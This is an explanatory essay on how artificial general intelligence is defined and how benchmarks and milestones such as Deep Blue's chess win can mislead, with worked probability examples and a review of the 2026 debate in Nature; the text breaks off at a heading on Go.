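# Benchmarks and milestones for artificial general intelligence, and how they can mislead

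## What AGI means and what a milestone is supposed to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. For most of the field's history, an AI system did one job, such as playing chess or reading handwriting. An AGI could do more or less any mental task that a person can. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build one, but researchers have no generally accepted test for it. People instead judge progress by signs such as a program beating the world chess champion, proving a theorem that mathematicians had given up on, or doing a freelancer's job well enough for the client to pay. Critics object that many of these signs measure the wrong capability, because a narrow system can produce some of them and most people could not. How far the critics are right depends partly on what the systems can do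 and partly on what "AGI" means, which is still unsettled.

### Where the term came from

The goal of building AGI is older than the term. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recounts. The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), where Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland argued that self-replicating factories and military production run by advanced AI would push evenly matched powers to arm before their rivals did. METR's *AGI*, an overview of definitions by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, quotes his description of systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and could serve in essentially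 any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

Few people noticed the first coinage, and the term spread from a second, independent one a few years later. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about powerful AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* dates this to about 2002, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, gives 2001. Goertzel objected to the rival term "strong AI" because philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. He also thought its opposite, "weak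 AI", was a rude name for a program as good at chess as Deep Blue.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term AGI appealed to researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as games and had lost sight of broadly capable machines. The word "general" was therefore partly a protest against a milestone, the 1997 defeat of chess champion Garry Kasparov by IBM's Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard the term as a put-down of everyone else's research, and she points out that some of those narrow projects later helped advance machine intelligence.

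The machine Minsky described could do physical work such as greasing a car. Mitchell says that when robots kept failing to fold laundry and turn doorknobs, the common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks, and the term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later of whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

### Four families of definition

The definition closest to ordinary usage compares an AI with a person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills, match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results, and sorts them into ten groups, including mathematics, working memory and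 visual processing. Each group is worth ten points, and a score of 100 counts as AGI. The standard is one educated adult rather than the combined expertise of all of them, and it deliberately excludes physical skill and economic value. Shane Legg sets a somewhat lower bar with "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he would accept that a system had reached this level if it passed all of those tasks and teams with full access to its workings then searched for months without finding a weak point.

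Companies tend to define AGI by its economic effects. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR lists variants that drop the tasks and use only results, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a test from Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, in which an AI agent does a job and passes if the employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI" has arrived once agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. These definitions describe something that matters even to people with no interest in theories of the mind, but they leave a lot open. Fletcher and Khan ask whether the system must outperform the best human at the job, an average one, or one picked at random. They add that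 the profit threshold came from the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, in which declaring AGI had contractual consequences, so the companies had reasons unrelated to the technology to hurry or delay the declaration.

François Chollet, the French computer scientist who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks both approaches measure the wrong thing. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand (its priors), how much relevant practice it had (its experience), and how far the tasks differ from that practice (the generalization difficulty). Suppose two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI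 Series*, from the organization that runs his benchmarks, accordingly defines AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as humans. On this view, the economic definition fails because a developer with unlimited training data can produce a skilled system that learns inefficiently. A system trained separately on every existing occupation might do most paid work and still fail at a new occupation.

The most demanding definition requires an AGI to match the best that any human has done. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that an AGI must show all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all". It would have to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, or a new genre of art, as Picasso or Mozart did; solving an equation would not be enough. Kantrowitz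 objected that such a system would be a superintelligence. Hassabis replied that individual humans have done these things with ordinary human brains, so a machine that did them would still be at the human level. That answers the objection for each achievement separately, but Hassabis wants one system that could make such advances in all these domains and also control a body as well as an athlete does, which no person has ever managed. Legg distinguishes minimal AGI from what he calls "full AGI", which could produce new scientific theories and symphonies and which he expects three to six years later.

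Some researchers reject the human yardstick altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using the well-educated adult as a standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American much the same, explaining that abilities can interfere with each other. Young children learn fast because their minds change so quickly, but this also makes them poor long-term planners. Goertzel himself concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general. This is a fair objection to the word "general", but a weaker one to the definitions, since "about as broad as a person" remains a meaningful standard even if people have a rather particular set of abilities.

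Whether GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, was an AGI depends on the definition, even for people who agree about everything it could do. That year Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced that AGI was already here, because the large language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that their reasoning separates generality from level of ability. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Hendrycks and colleagues, who require both generality and a high level of ability, later scored GPT-4 at 27 out of 100.

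Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise across more definitions. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he checked whether the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks held under each family of definitions. It held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on human test batteries or learning efficiency, and it could not be judged under the economic ones without data on how far AI had replaced workers. He chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, and the systems have improved a great deal since. But his explanation for the disagreement does not depend on either. He argues that the definitions measure different quantities, so the results will not necessarily agree as systems improve.

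### Milestones, benchmarks and what can distort them

A milestone is a single achievement that people take as a sign of progress toward AGI. Beating Garry Kasparov at chess was one. Another, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, would be for a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers give to many systems to compare them. Anyone with access can rerun a benchmark on a new model, but many milestones happen only once, under conditions the builders chose. If the milestone is a discovery, later systems trained on the published record can't make it independently once it is public.

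It also matters which system reached the milestone. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of two technology executives saying that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, amounted to AGI. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, points out that, by OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model had produced the proposed proof, which outside experts had not yet examined. Astra's role was to formalize and verify the proof. People who read only the headlines can easily credit one system with the combined achievements of several.

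Benchmark scores can mislead because of contamination, which means that the answers to a test, or hints of them, were in the model's training data. OpenAI, for example, funded the development of FrontierMath, a set of problems that take professional mathematicians hours, and had access to the test data while it was building its o3 model. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* gives this as a possible reason for part of o3's success. Keeping the questions secret helps, but may not solve the problem completely. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes new forms of contamination that arise because models still reason best about subjects covered in their training.

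A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between systems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, so even a much better mathematician could score at most 2.4 points higher.

The harness is the software around a model during a test, which sets the model's tools, memory and budget. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, the same Astra model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It is unclear which score reflects the model's ability. Burnell and colleagues compare the problem to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose the parts and people will use the whole system.

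An AI system has an uneven ability profile, often called "jagged" intelligence, when it performs very well on some tasks but poorly on others that people find no harder. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain new information. An early account of this pattern is Moravec's paradox, first described in 1988, which holds that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa.

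### What the strongest systems of late 2026 can do

The strongest systems now solve research-level mathematics problems, including some that specialists had failed to solve for generations. They write software, browse the web and operate a computer much as an office worker would. Astra can usually work out the rules of an unfamiliar game without instructions and win in fewer moves than a typical person. It still fails a substantial share of longer computer tasks. Goertzel, who uses Astra in his own work, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that he finds it lacks a creative spark.

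### From one ability to the rest

People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. Many psychologists attribute this to a common "g factor", which Goertzel loosely connected to the "general" in AGI. Other researchers, including the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan, dispute that explanation and think intelligence tests largely measure what a culture teaches. Either way, the correlation is useful. An employer who learns that an applicant has a doctorate in physics can safely assume that she is able to follow a long conversation, plan a week's work and learn a new computer program, without testing her on any of these.

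Nobody has shown that the same assumption is safe for machines, and it sometimes fails. Fletcher and Khan note that Google's search engine has recalled facts better than any single person for at least a decade, yet nobody has called it an AGI. Mitchell points out that a machine that gets a certain score on an exam can't necessarily do what a person with that score could do. Psychologists have long studied this problem as construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that people debating general intelligence in AI have rarely referred to their research. A test can pass a system that lacks general ability (a false positive) or fail a system or person that has it (a false negative). For example, a test that required a theory like relativity, a great painting or a famous theorem would fail most people.

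## Arguments about what a passed test can prove

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Reasoning can't be observed directly either, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that it has no agreed unit, unlike length or weight. A reasoning benchmark therefore only collects answers, and somebody has to argue that those answers reveal reasoning.

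*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into the ability it is meant to measure, the task that stands in for that ability, and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, the ability is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is to write a short answer to each problem, and the metric is whether that answer exactly matches the correct one. The inference from score to ability can fail at any of these points. AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that work out neatly by hand. A model's AIME score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do on similar problems with awkward numbers, in which case the test lacks what psychologists call predictive validity. Other checks are whether the questions cover every important part of the ability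 (content validity), and whether scores rise and fall with scores on tests of similar abilities, and only those (convergent and discriminant validity).

Many benchmark makers skip these checks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are rough because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately. A benchmark can also be valid even if its makers never argued that it was.

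### How far a pass should change a belief

What we can learn from a test result depends on how often the test produces false positives and false negatives.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system has roughly human-level general ability, and an 80% chance that it is narrow. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 would be general and 800 narrow. If 90% of general systems and 80% of narrow ones pass Test A, then 180 general and 640 narrow systems would pass. The chance that a passing system is general would be 180 in 820, or 22%, barely above the original 20%. If 90% of general systems also pass Test B, but only 5% of narrow ones do, then 180 general and 40 narrow systems would pass, and the chance would be 180 in 220, or 82%.

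Test C requires a feat of genius that 1% of general systems and 0.01% of narrow ones can manage. If 20,000 out of 100,000 systems are general, 200 general and 8 narrow ones pass, so a pass raises the probability that a system is general from 20% to about 96%.

| Test | General systems that pass | Narrow systems that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
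| B | 90% | 5% | 82% | 3% |
| C | 1% | 0.01% | 96% | 20% |

The observer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the system is general. A pass multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two pass rates, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. This ratio is about 1.1 for Test A, 18 for Test B and 100 for Test C. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which is about generative AI in science, says that evidence "lives in the denominator", meaning the rate at which a result turns up even when the claim is false. If that rate is as high as the rate when the claim is true, even many positive results don't support the claim.

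A failure on Test C leaves the belief that a system is general at about 20%, because 99% of general systems fail it too. Critics who say that most people could not come up with a theory like relativity are therefore right that failing to do so shows very little, but their point doesn't weaken the evidence from a pass.

A pass is weaker evidence if the 0.01% figure is too low. If 0.1% of narrow systems can do the feat, the belief after a pass is 71% instead of 96%. If 1% can, a pass should not change the belief at all. If 5% can, perhaps because engineers find it easier to build a specialist for the job, as they did with chess, a pass should lower the belief to about 5%. Nobody knows this rate in advance, because few systems attempt such a feat and no one has a list of all the narrow systems that somebody might build.

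People tend to guess the rate by imagining how a person would do the task. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason this goes wrong. A short exam can show whether a student understands a concept because its questions catch the mistakes people typically make. A model can get every question right and still misunderstand the concept in a way no student would. The paper tested concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and found that this happened often, even in models that did well on conventional benchmarks. Those models are now old and the rates will have changed, but the reasoning applies to any system whose mistakes are unlike people's.

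### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet gives a more general explanation of false positives. He points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with the general ability that people use to learn everything else. Skill at chess is therefore good evidence of that ability in a person, but a machine may have acquired the skill in some other way. Chollet writes that developers can "buy" skill for a machine by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data.

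He gives an example of each. An engineer could work out how to solve one type of IQ-test puzzle and write the solution as a program. The program would pass, but the only intelligence involved would be the engineer's. The example for data is a table that stores situations along with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough entries, such a table could play any video game well. Adding entries would raise its score indefinitely without making it any better at dealing with a situation unlike all the stored ones.

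Chollet's formal definition is meant to discount skill that developers supplied through priors and experience. It measures the priors, experience and generalization difficulty from his informal version as amounts of information. Priors are the information the system starts with, and experience is the information that practice adds, each relative to the size of the task's solution. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the system would still have to work out if it had only its priors and the simplest program that performed perfectly during practice. The formula also needs a scope, which is the set of tasks on which people want to compare systems, weighted by how much they value each.

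A simple example illustrates generalization difficulty. A system trains on two points on a line, −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both. The test point is −0.1, labelled "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

Leaving out some refinements, a system's score on one task is

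skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the weighted average over the whole scope. Chollet measures the amounts of information by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce them. Suppose the shortest solution to some task is 1,000 bits long, and two systems end up equally skilled at it. The first started with 100 of those bits, picked up 300 from practice and worked out the other 600 itself. The second started with 600, picked up 200 and worked out 200. Roughly speaking, the first gets 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and the second gets 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. An ordinary benchmark would call it a tie.

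Nobody can compute these numbers for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does something. Chollet admits that measuring prior knowledge in full would be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. This condition is hard to meet with a language model trained on a large part of everything people have written. The definition is more useful as a checklist for test makers. Following it means using tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, limiting practice, stating what knowledge the test assumes, and checking whether scores predict success at anything in the real world. Chollet built the first ARC-AGI puzzles along these lines.

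### Benchmarks that claim to be general

In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English-language tasks, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, quote the announcement as an example of a claim that goes far beyond the test. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. It has one room for carrots and another for things you find on a wall, but the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark for "language understanding" or "visual understanding" is also a small collection that somebody put together and presented as the whole.

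They support this by examining how the benchmarks' makers chose the contents. The makers of GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, informally asked colleagues for ideas, got 30 proposals and filtered them mainly on practical grounds, such as licences, awkward file formats and whether models still had room to improve. The result had no particular connection to any theory of language understanding, and linguists noticed that it hardly tested negation. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, took its categories from a database of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States, and only about 1% each from China and India.

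The museum comparison proves less than it seems to, because a test doesn't have to cover everything. A school exam that covers a tenth of the syllabus can still show whether a student knows the rest, provided the questions are a fair sample. GLUE's real weakness is that nobody had any reason to think its tasks were a fair sample of language use. Raji and colleagues go further and think no dataset could measure general ability, however many tasks were added. They would keep benchmarks for specific practical tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a system's errors or removing parts of it to see what each contributes. They explicitly leave AGI aside and discuss only the smaller claims about vision and language. But if a fair sample is hard to choose for language, it is harder still to choose for everything a person can think about.

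### When a test becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The arithmetic above shows why. Suppose Test B becomes famous and companies start building systems specifically to pass it. General systems pass as often as before, but the pass rate of narrow systems rises from 5% to 60%. A pass that used to raise the observer's belief to 82% now raises it only to 27%, even though the questions are the same.

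Benchmark scores can mislead because someone cheated, as when the Chinese company Baidu broke the rules of the ImageNet competition to make its products look better, but more often they mislead without any cheating. Chollet notes that winning entries on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, are often too specialized to the contest to be used on the real problem behind it. Raji and colleagues worry that competing for the top of a leaderboard leaves researchers across the field less time for questions the leaderboard doesn't cover.

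Milestones are open to the same effect, perhaps more so. A company that announces years ahead that it will reach a milestone can devote money, engineers and custom training data to that one achievement. The achievement is then weaker evidence of general ability than if the system had managed it without anyone aiming for it. It may still be just as valuable in itself. A proof is still correct if a hundred engineers worked towards it, and a drug is just as useful to patients if the program that found it can do nothing else.

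### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay in which four researchers from philosophy, computer science and linguistics argue that AGI has already arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They leave out requirements that no individual person meets, such as never making mistakes or mastering every field.

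They propose a series of increasingly difficult tests instead of one decisive test. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, their university, describes its three levels. The first, which they name after the Turing test, consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is the expert level, with gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. In their view, the best language models had already passed the first two levels, and the third is irrelevant because hardly any human passes it. "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates," they write in a passage quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers.

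*Nature* later printed a short reply from three critics, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus put a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, on his website. In it, the three argue that success on any number of benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. Companies increasingly train their systems on the tests themselves or on artificial data that closely resembles them, and the systems then do worse in real situations that differ only a little. In one study of medical AI, models kept giving correct answers after researchers removed key information from the questions, which casts doubt on how they reached those answers.

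Their second argument is that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons have a flexible grasp of abstract ideas. The critics also describe a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but a test that recorded only those ratings would have missed that people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment when the evidence was thin or mixed, whereas the models tended to give a confident verdict anyway.

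Some of their supporting evidence is now weak. They played down the mathematical results of early 2026 as quick recombinations of known techniques, often applied to obscure problems, but AI systems have since solved problems that specialists had worked on for generations. They also cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Even if correct, that estimate measures how far businesses will adopt AI, and a fully general system could have little economic effect in its early years. Neither point affects their main argument that a list of passed tests is not enough to prove general intelligence.

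Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The critics say that AGI originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations and the ability to pursue goals independently, and they accuse Chen and colleagues of replacing this with something easier. Chen and colleagues concede that language models do not set their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. An oracle can be generally intelligent under their definition but not under the critics', which requires the independent pursuit of goals.

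### Whether many tests are better than one

The cascade is more persuasive than a single test, but how much more depends on whether the tests can all go wrong for the same reason. If a system passes ten tests as weak as Test A, which 80% of narrow systems pass, and each gives narrow systems an independent chance to fail, the observer's belief rises from 20% to 45%. Passing two independent tests like Test B would raise it to almost 99%. But if every narrow system that passes the first of those two tests also passes the second, the belief stays near 82% after the second pass.

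In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, since revised to address the *Nature* essay, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) object that a cascade "inherits the validity of the tests from which it is assembled". If the separate levels do not measure general intelligence, combining them won't either. The two authors also suggest that the common cause of error might be training data, since a score reflects both what a system can do and what material it has encountered. Nobody outside the company can separate the two, because the training data is secret and keeps changing. An olympiad, a PhD-level exam and a conversation may be more alike than they look for a model that has read past olympiad papers, textbooks and millions of conversations. A failure may also reflect unfamiliar material rather than a lack of intelligence, since an intelligent adult will fail a test on a subject she has never encountered.

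This is a serious objection, but "inherits" is too strong. Pieces of evidence that are each inconclusive can together make a good case, as long as they don't all come from the same source. A system that passes many dissimilar tests without special preparation is also hard to explain as a narrow system, because a narrow system is by definition bad at most things. The best addition to the cascade would be tests whose answers could not have been in anyone's training data. That is part of the appeal of unpublished puzzles, unsolved mathematical problems, and the Einstein test, in which a model that knows only the science from before a discovery has to make the discovery itself.

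### Judging people by what they do

Against critics who want to see more than behaviour, Chen and colleagues argue that people judge each other's intelligence by conversation and problem solving, and that it would be unfair to ask more of a machine. When we assess other people, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads", as Daily Nous quotes them. Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) traces this argument to functionalism, a theory that defines minds by what they do.

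In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that a sufficiently large look-up table, with a stored response to every possible typed input, would pass any test that uses a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He adds that treating people and machines differently is not prejudice, because the fact that an answer came from an unaided human is itself evidence. A shopper can normally recognize fruit at a glance, but she should look more closely if she learns that many people have been making convincing imitations. People who lack ordinary mental abilities almost never pass a hard exam without help, so the false positive rate in the earlier arithmetic is tiny for humans. The rate for machines is unknown, so an observer can apply the same rule to both and still reasonably conclude more from a human's pass.

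Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He argues that engineers designed language models to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and that this known mechanism explains their behaviour without assuming intelligence. But knowing what engineers trained a system to do is different from knowing how it does it. Similarly, explaining how evolution shaped the brain would not show that people don't think. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* essay with three others, says of the people who build these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

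Maudlin's look-up table shows that good answers do not prove there is a mind behind them. This is less of a problem for people who use "AGI" to mean a range of abilities, since a table with a good response to everything would have those abilities. For them, the internal process matters because it helps predict how the system will handle tasks that nobody has tested yet.

The same difference explains an exchange about learning speed. Critics often object that language models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. The two are equally good at chess, but the second would probably learn a different game faster, and Chollet's definition is about how efficiently a system learns new skills.

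### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt that there is any threshold to test for. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which produced an explosion nobody could miss and changed world politics at once. They argue that no particular level of capability stands out as the point where a system becomes general, and that reaching whatever level people agree on would have no immediate effect on the world.

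The essay finds a flaw in each way of defining AGI. A definition based on economic impact describes the state of the world more than the system. For instance, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society allows it to run experiments on people, which no laboratory test can settle. Definitions based on humanlike internal processes are hard to apply because nobody can observe those processes well, and a system without them will eventually pass a behavioural substitute such as the Turing test. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage companies to build systems that beat the benchmarks, whether or not the systems are useful. To show how loose the usual criteria are, the essay imagines a much more competent version of o3, OpenAI's model of the time, that can find and run any software on the internet. It would be superhuman at chess because it would download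 a chess program. It might well count as AGI under several definitions, even though it would be unable to learn a new skill from experience.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks people set it, from power, which is how far it can change its surroundings. Power depends on what people connect the system to and allow it to do. Businesses took decades to reorganize themselves around electricity and computers, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace. So a company's announcement that it has built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans, and people could identify the transformative system only in hindsight.

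The essay makes a good case for ignoring such announcements, especially since companies have a financial interest in making them. Its forecast of slow adoption is less certain because it rests on earlier technologies, and software that people can reach through a browser may spread faster than electric motors did. A single capability could also still matter when it first appears. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might one day improve itself repeatedly and without limit, and they want early warning systems for that. A government that followed their advice would ignore a declaration of AGI, but it would want to know quickly if AI systems had begun to design better AI systems on their own.

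## The record of earlier milestones, from chess to conversation

Nobody can know in advance how often narrow systems will pass a test, but a few famous milestones now provide some evidence. People said beforehand what a machine's success would show, and once a machine succeeded, researchers could examine what else it could do.

### Four forecasts for 1967

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, gave a speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh that he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. The speech, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contained four forecasts for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that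 critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

Only the chess forecast came true on a clear date, in May 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov almost thirty years after the deadline. The theorem forecast came true somewhere between 30 and 60 years late, depending on what counts as important and whether the machine has to choose the question. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, but they planned the proof themselves and used the computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question open since the 1930s, but people had posed the question and few outside the field had heard of it. AI systems now prove theorems whose importance nobody disputes. Critics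 have accepted some computer-composed music, but no single piece settled whether that forecast had come true. The psychology forecast has not come true, since most psychologists still state their theories in words.

Simon and Newell were extrapolating from small successes. Their own program could find proofs in elementary logic, another played what they called "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play rudimentary chess. They explained why these programs mattered by dividing problems into two kinds. A well-structured problem can be stated in numbers and solved by a known, practical method. An ill-structured problem has a vague goal, involves words instead of numbers, or has no practical method of solution. Their example of the second kind was an executive drafting a sick-leave policy. Computers had so far handled only well-structured problems, but Simon and Newell believed that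 heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search, would let computers handle the rest. They expected the range of problems machines could solve to become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

A computer chess champion was therefore supposed to show progress on problems like the sick-leave policy. But chess has fixed rules and an exact goal. It was ill-structured only because no computer of the 1950s could search far enough to play it well, and a faster computer could overcome that limit without being any better at drafting policies.

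### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that the programs able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, not just chess players. They might even refuse a game because they would rather discuss poetry. He thought that real intelligence requires the ability to step outside a system and look at it as a whole, and that nobody could play the best chess without this ability.

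When asked at a press conference in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, Kasparov replied "No way" (Scientific American, 1990). Ten months later Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen at a tournament in California.

Deep Blue chose its moves mainly by calculation. From the current position it generated its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies, then its replies to those, typically looking six to eight moves ahead and much further in sharp positions. A formula scored each resulting position on features such as king safety and pawn arrangement. The program then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each side would always choose its best move. The 1997 version could examine about 200 million positions a second on chips IBM had designed solely for chess. Grandmasters helped the engineers adjust the formula.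 In François Chollet's terms, Deep Blue's skill came from the prior knowledge and hardware that IBM supplied.

To an opponent, Deep Blue's calculation could look like human judgment. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov describes the first game of an earlier match, in February 1996, when the machine pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. He saw no forced way for it to win the pawn back, and considered the sacrifice "a wonderful and extremely human move", of the kind a strong player makes on a feeling about the position. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated, further ahead than a human could, that it would recover the pawn.

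Kasparov lost that game but won the match. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, used the occasion to reread Hofstadter's forecast. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he pointed out that Deep Blue could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality". It could not answer even chess questions that a child who has just learned the rules can answer, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

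Davis still thought that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out where the machine was weak and steering play towards those weaknesses. The next year this was no longer enough, and Kasparov lost to Deep Blue. Davis had allowed for that possibility, and claimed only that a reasoner who can abstract is far more adaptable than one who can't. That may well be true, but Deep Blue refuted Hofstadter's stronger claim that chess at the highest level requires the ability to abstract.

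Simon conceded a different mistake. He told a New York Times reporter that he had expected computers to catch up through selectivity, a sense of where to look, and had not foreseen how much brute force would contribute (The Spokesman-Review ran the article as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*). He still called what Deep Blue did thinking, because it discarded useless lines as a person does. Others strongly disagreed. The dispute hardly matters for judging the milestone, because the process produced only chess moves, whatever one calls it.

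### Go

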